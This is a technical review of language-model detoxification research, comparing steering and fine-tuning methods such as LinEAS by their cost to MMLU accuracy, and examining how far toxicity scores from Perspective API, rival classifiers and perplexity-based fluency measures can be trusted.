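Much of the damage to LLaMA2 and Falcon probably comes from imitating a weaker model. Training LLaMA2 on ordinary GPT-2 XL text, not selected to detoxify, lowered its MMLU score by 4 points without making it less toxic. Distilling the detoxifying texts from a stronger model might therefore preserve more knowledge, though the paper includes no such test. LM-Steer, another baseline, changes how the model represents each token. It reduced LLaMA2's capability much less, reaching a toxicity probability of 0.19 with 40.8% on MMLU.

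The writing also became more uniform. At the high learning rate, the number of distinct word pairs fell by 34% to 47%. Perplexity also fell in all three models, which would normally suggest better fluency. Training repeated each of the 640 texts nearly 40 times for each model, and many of the texts resemble news reports. Given a remark about attitudes to bisexual people, GPT-2 XL and OPT continued with the same words, "That is the sentiment behind a new study released Wednesday". This continuation is polite and grammatical but of little use for simulating a forum.

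### LinEAS

Measured losses were much smaller for a steering method that learns its shifts. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduce LinEAS, which gives each number $z$ in the chosen layers its own scale $\omega$ and shift $b$:

$$T(z)=\omega z+b$$

Training adjusts these so that the values on toxic sentences, after the change, are distributed like the values on non-toxic ones. To compare the two sets for one number, the method sorts each and takes the average squared difference:

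$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde u_i-\tilde v_i)^2$$

Here $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ are the $i$th smallest values on the toxic and non-toxic sentences. Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3 on toxic sentences and 0, 2 and 4 on non-toxic ones. Both sets average 2, so shifting by the difference of means would change nothing. LinEAS can map the toxic values exactly onto the non-toxic ones with a scale of 2 and a shift of −2.

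LinEAS also trains the changes at all layers together, so those at later layers can be adjusted for the effects of earlier ones. It needs only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The next table compares it with adding a difference of means at every layer. Each cell gives the values for the unmodified model, LinEAS and the difference of means, in that order. Toxicity is the share of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, using prompts designed to provoke abuse. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

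| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1% / 12.7% / 5.8% | 13.7 / 14.1 / 19.3 | 61.0% / 60.0% / 37.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4% / 4.0% / 2.4% | 14.8 / 15.5 / 23.5 | 53.0% / 52.2% / 26.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6% / 12.1% / 0.3% | 8.5 / 8.4 / over 1,000 | 48.3% / 48.1% / 23.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2% / 15.4% / 9.3% | 10.7 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 74.3% / 73.6% / 48.6% |

These are probably base models. Rodríguez and colleagues identify them only by family and size, but call a model they use as a judge "Qwen-7B-Instruct".

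LinEAS lowered toxicity by 35% to 70% and never lowered MMLU accuracy by a full point. On Qwen 7B, changing only about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity about as much as changing all of them, and did less damage. Reinforcement learning preserved accuracy just as well as LinEAS and removed more toxicity on these prompts in all four models. However, it took about ten times as long to train, and its reward came from the same classifier that scored the results. Inference-time intervention preserved accuracy even better than LinEAS on all four models, but removed less toxicity.

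The difference-of-means method badly damaged general capability, and perplexity on ordinary text can understate the damage. Qwen 7B's perplexity rose by only a fifth, but its MMLU score fell by 26 points. With 1,024 sentences of each kind instead of 32, the score fell by about 6 points, so much of the damage to Qwen 7B came from a poorly estimated direction. DeepSeek still collapsed with the extra data.

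Nobody judged the text that LinEAS produced in this toxicity experiment, but the banana experiment by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gives some reason for concern. When they applied LinEAS to every token, a fairy tale about an old man in a forest turned into a passage about an ancient Chinese text. With a gate, the story stayed on topic. In their toxicity tests, the gate also cut LinEAS's toxicity from 9.8% to 4.0% on the smaller Qwen model and from 6.5% to 2.3% on Gemma. MMLU remained within 1.5 points of the unmodified models.

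### How large are the losses, and what has nobody tested?

Measured as a share of accuracy above guessing, the loss was 1% to 3% for LinEAS, 33% to 45% for UniDetox at the high learning rate, and between half and all for the difference of means at every layer. Among the other experiments in earlier sections, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own clean writing did not reduce accuracy, DExperts lowered the same model's accuracy by 8 points, and strict filtering before pretraining lowered question-answering performance by about 2%.

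Reducing toxicity doesn't have to reduce capability much, then, but no strength is safe for every model and method. Goyal and colleagues' strength of 1.5 ruined GPT-2's output but left Gemma's readable. Even gated methods can reduce capability substantially. When Herbster and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, one gated method lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the original. They also had a judge compare the steered model's open-ended answers with the unsteered model's. Detoxification papers could usefully do the same with continuations.

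Long-form writing has had very little testing. Most of these experiments generate about 20 tokens, and small faults add up over longer texts. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the text, 18% of 20-token continuations would go wrong, compared with more than 99% of 500-token ones.

Step-by-step reasoning and code should be at least as fragile, because one wrong token can spoil everything after it. None of the main evaluations of sparse-autoencoder steering, UniDetox and LinEAS requires the model to write out a solution or a working program. MMLU includes mathematics and computer science questions, but they are multiple choice.

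A base model used for moderation or research on abuse needs to be able to recognise toxicity. Goyal and colleagues argue that detoxification should stop a model from producing toxic language without erasing its knowledge of such language. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, with per-token steering, about the history of swear words and why slurs do harm. Its answers were much the same as without steering, except that some of the offensive words were censored or garbled. But they judged this by reading the answers, and did not measure how accurately a steered base model can tell abuse from harmless text.

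## How far can the toxicity and fluency scores be trusted?

Toxicity and fluency scores can show large differences between methods tested side by side. They are much less reliable for comparing results across papers or ranking methods with close scores. The most widely used toxicity classifier has changed without notice and will shut down on 31 December 2026. The usual measure of fluency gives better scores to predictable text, whether or not it is good.

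### How Perspective became the yardstick

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. The service was free, accepted raw text and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They argue that researchers kept using it out of habit. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, relied on Perspective, researchers needed its scores to compare new results with older ones. Zhang and colleagues still chose it in 2026, partly for its standing in research.

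A Perspective score is also a poorer guide to probability than it looks. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score $s$ were exactly right for that even mix, the chance that a text is toxic in a collection with a toxic share of $\pi$ would be

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If a classifier's scores are calibrated on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a text from that mix is toxic. The chance falls to 50% if a tenth of the model's output is toxic, and to 8% if only one text in 100 is. This may partly explain why Welbl and colleagues found that most of the high scores remaining after strong detoxification were false alarms.

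### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not choose an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
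| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score, prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score, original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% on these counts, though the paper reports 49%. Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version is probably the better classifier, but its scores still aren't comparable with old ones.

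HELM had been running for only about six months when the team rescored its 37 models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd.

The effect on detoxification research was larger. UDDIA, a 2022 method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same text scored 0.236 a few months later. That drop is about twice the gap between GeDi and DExperts in Liu and colleagues' 2021 results. The UDDIA paper's figures for older methods came from that 2021 experiment. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the older methods than in its own paper.

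Rescoring only the continuations also leaves the prompt labels out of date. Many of the prompts that RealToxicityPrompts labels toxic no longer count as toxic, so a model tested on them faces an easier set than the label suggests. Updating the prompt labels as well raised the measured toxicity after toxic prompts.

### What the closure does to benchmarks

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason for closing Perspective, and offers no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or produce a new one. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on the service will become impossible to reproduce.

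To archive what they could, they scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores with identifiers in place of the texts. They want researchers to use this archive only as a fixed historical reference, and to grade new work with human labels or calibrated open-weight classifiers. They set out ten requirements for a successor, including that its maintainers give every version a citable number, state exactly what the tool measures, and keep it independent of the models it grades. They also ask Jigsaw to release the old model versions and the instructions it gave annotators.

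The archive is of limited use for detoxification because it has no scores for text that a model has yet to write. Researchers can use it to check how closely a replacement for Perspective agrees with it on the same texts. To compare a new method with RAD or DExperts, they will have to rescore the old outputs, if they were released, or run the old methods again.

### Possible replacements

Detoxify is the obvious substitute, because many papers use it and anyone can keep a copy of a particular version. But Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it measures much the same kind of toxicity as Perspective and probably makes some of the same mistakes. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *UniDetox* used Detoxify as its main classifier and Perspective as a second one, which is a weaker check than using two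 unrelated classifiers.

Open classifiers trained on other data agree less with Perspective. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best open replacement that *Whispering Experts* (2024) found had a kappa of 0.66 with Perspective. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.33 between Perspective and a classifier trained on ToxiGen, on text from RealToxicityPrompts. If two classifiers each flagged a tenth of all texts, they would share about seven in ten of their flags at a kappa of 0.66, and about four in ten at 0.33.

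A language model can also judge toxicity, and it can rate how severe the abuse is, which Perspective's score does not measure. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), ratings from GPT-4.1 nano correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, and those from the much cheaper Gemma 3 4B at 0.72. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared judges on rewritten sentences in nine languages, and a purpose-built toxicity classifier beat every language model only in Chinese. On the human-labelled data in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), however, small fine-tuned classifiers did slightly better than language models, and Perspective did no better than chance.

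Choosing the best judge is hard even with human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the ranking of toxicity judges changed with the measure of agreement and with assumptions about what raters would have answered if they could have picked more than one option. A commercial judge can also change without notice, as Perspective did, which using an open-weight model with a published prompt avoids.

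Large differences in toxicity between methods tend to hold when the classifier changes. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) rescored text from detoxified versions of GPT-Neo with four classifiers, and all four rated text from its best methods as far less toxic than text from standard reinforcement learning. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) got the same relative results from Perspective and an open classifier. Small differences are less reliable. For example, TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 nearly disappeared under Detoxify.

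### Tuning a method on its own grader

Every classifier makes errors, and a method that searches for low scores will select some text that the classifier wrongly scores as low. Suppose the true toxicity of a prompt's continuations averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the classifier's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. A program generates several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest score.

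| Continuations generated | Average score of the one kept | Its average true toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Only half of the apparent improvement is real, because the program selects for lucky errors as much as for harmless text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell-shaped variation. If $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma_x$ the spread of true toxicity and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the spread of the errors, a text with score $s$ has an expected true toxicity of

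$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The fraction of the improvement that is real shrinks as a model becomes less toxic. If true toxicity varied by only 0.03 while the errors stayed at 0.10, just 8% of the improvement would be real.

Random scoring errors exaggerate progress, but systematic ones can make the output worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. A good one (true quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each appear 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) appears 2% of the time. A flawed scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad output scores slightly higher than the good one. Keeping the highest-scoring of four samples raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because the bad output seldom appears. With more samples, it is more likely to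 appear and be selected, so average quality falls to 0.70 with 25 samples and 0.47 with 100.

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in real models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the large model's score rose, then fell. The score fell less with larger imitations. The task was following instructions, so the exact curves may not apply to toxicity.

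Researchers have often evaluated detoxification methods with the same tool they used to develop them. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), for example, used Perspective's score as the training reward. In the SGEAT experiment, where Perspective chose the training text, its toxicity scores fell further than human raters' scores did. The simple remedy is to use a separate evaluator, as Welbl and colleagues did in their filtering experiment. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise kept some of its probes out of training to use for testing.

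### What perplexity gets wrong

Nonsense can have a good perplexity. For *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a web corpus, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison.

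Ordinary repetition can also make bad text score as fluent. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) scored good Wikipedia text with GPT-2 Large, then repeated the last ten tokens of each passage three times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 14. This matters for activation steering, which can make a model repeat itself. When *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored steered text with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity did not match judgements of coherence.

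Good writing about an unpredictable subject gets a bad perplexity score. In the Wikipedia experiment, a list of wrestling video games with numbered titles had a perplexity of 10, while a plain sentence about Nero's wish to be popular had 188. A faithful continuation of an odd prompt has higher perplexity because it may need slang or rare names. A detoxified model could lower the perplexity of its output by drifting from such a prompt into ordinary prose.

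Perplexity scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Those reported for unmodified GPT-2 Large range from 4.13 to 25.45, partly because of differences in temperature. Changing the judging model, the prompts or the sampling rule will also change the score.

A few ruined outputs can be hard to detect from an average perplexity. Suppose that 95 of 100 continuations have a perplexity of 10 and the other five are gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000. Averaging the surprise over all the tokens and then taking the exponential gives 12.6, which looks like slight damage everywhere. Averaging the 100 perplexities gives 59.5. If the five bad texts were instead repetitive loops with a perplexity of 2, the first method would give 9.2, and detoxification would seem to have improved the model.

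Reporting word variety alongside perplexity catches the most obvious repetition within a text, but it can miss a generator that repeats the same few texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that, for any finite collection of equal-length texts, a generator that writes at most three of them can match both the collection's perplexity and its average word variety within each text.

### Twenty tokens is too short

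The usual 20-token sample is roughly 15 words, which is seldom enough for a model to change subject, so loss of topic hardly shows. Welbl and colleagues also found that 20 tokens can be too little context for judging toxicity, and that cutting text at a fixed length sometimes leaves part of a word that is itself rude. When they repeated their tests with longer samples and removed unfinished sentences at the end, the overall pattern was similar, and human and automatic scores tended to agree more. However, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, about 100 tokens of English, so it ignores anything toxic that appears later in a longer sample.

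### What a fair comparison needs

Every method's strength can be adjusted, so one result per method is weak evidence of which is better. Researchers should run each method at several strengths, with the same prompts, sampling settings and perplexity judge, and plot toxicity against fluency. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) argues for a similar approach to comparing text generators, after finding that minor differences in word variety produced entirely different perplexity rankings.

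The toxicity score should come from a classifier that none of the methods used, preferably one trained on different data. Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the generated text and the date of scoring, so that others can rescore all the outputs together.

Researchers also need to know whether each continuation fits its prompt. People judge this best, but a language model can rate more text if researchers check a sample of its ratings. In Franca and Tong's experiment, the best language-model judge ranked 12 generators much as human raters did, with a correlation of 0.67. The choice of judge can change which system ranks first. In a 2025 competition for rewriting rude sentences, the system described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) came first in several languages on automatic scores but third under a language-model judge. A judge that reads one text at a time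 will miss a model that keeps writing the same thing, so researchers also need to compare whole sets of outputs.

Every comparison should include rejection sampling, using the same amount of computation as the method under test. Keeping the lowest-scoring of $n$ continuations moves the model at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats from its original behaviour over the whole text, or at most 0.64 nats for four continuations and 2.26 for 25. On GPT-2 Large, matching RAD's computation allows rejection sampling to choose from three or four ordinary continuations. On LLaMA 65B, RAD adds less computation than a second continuation would need, so rejection sampling would have only one.
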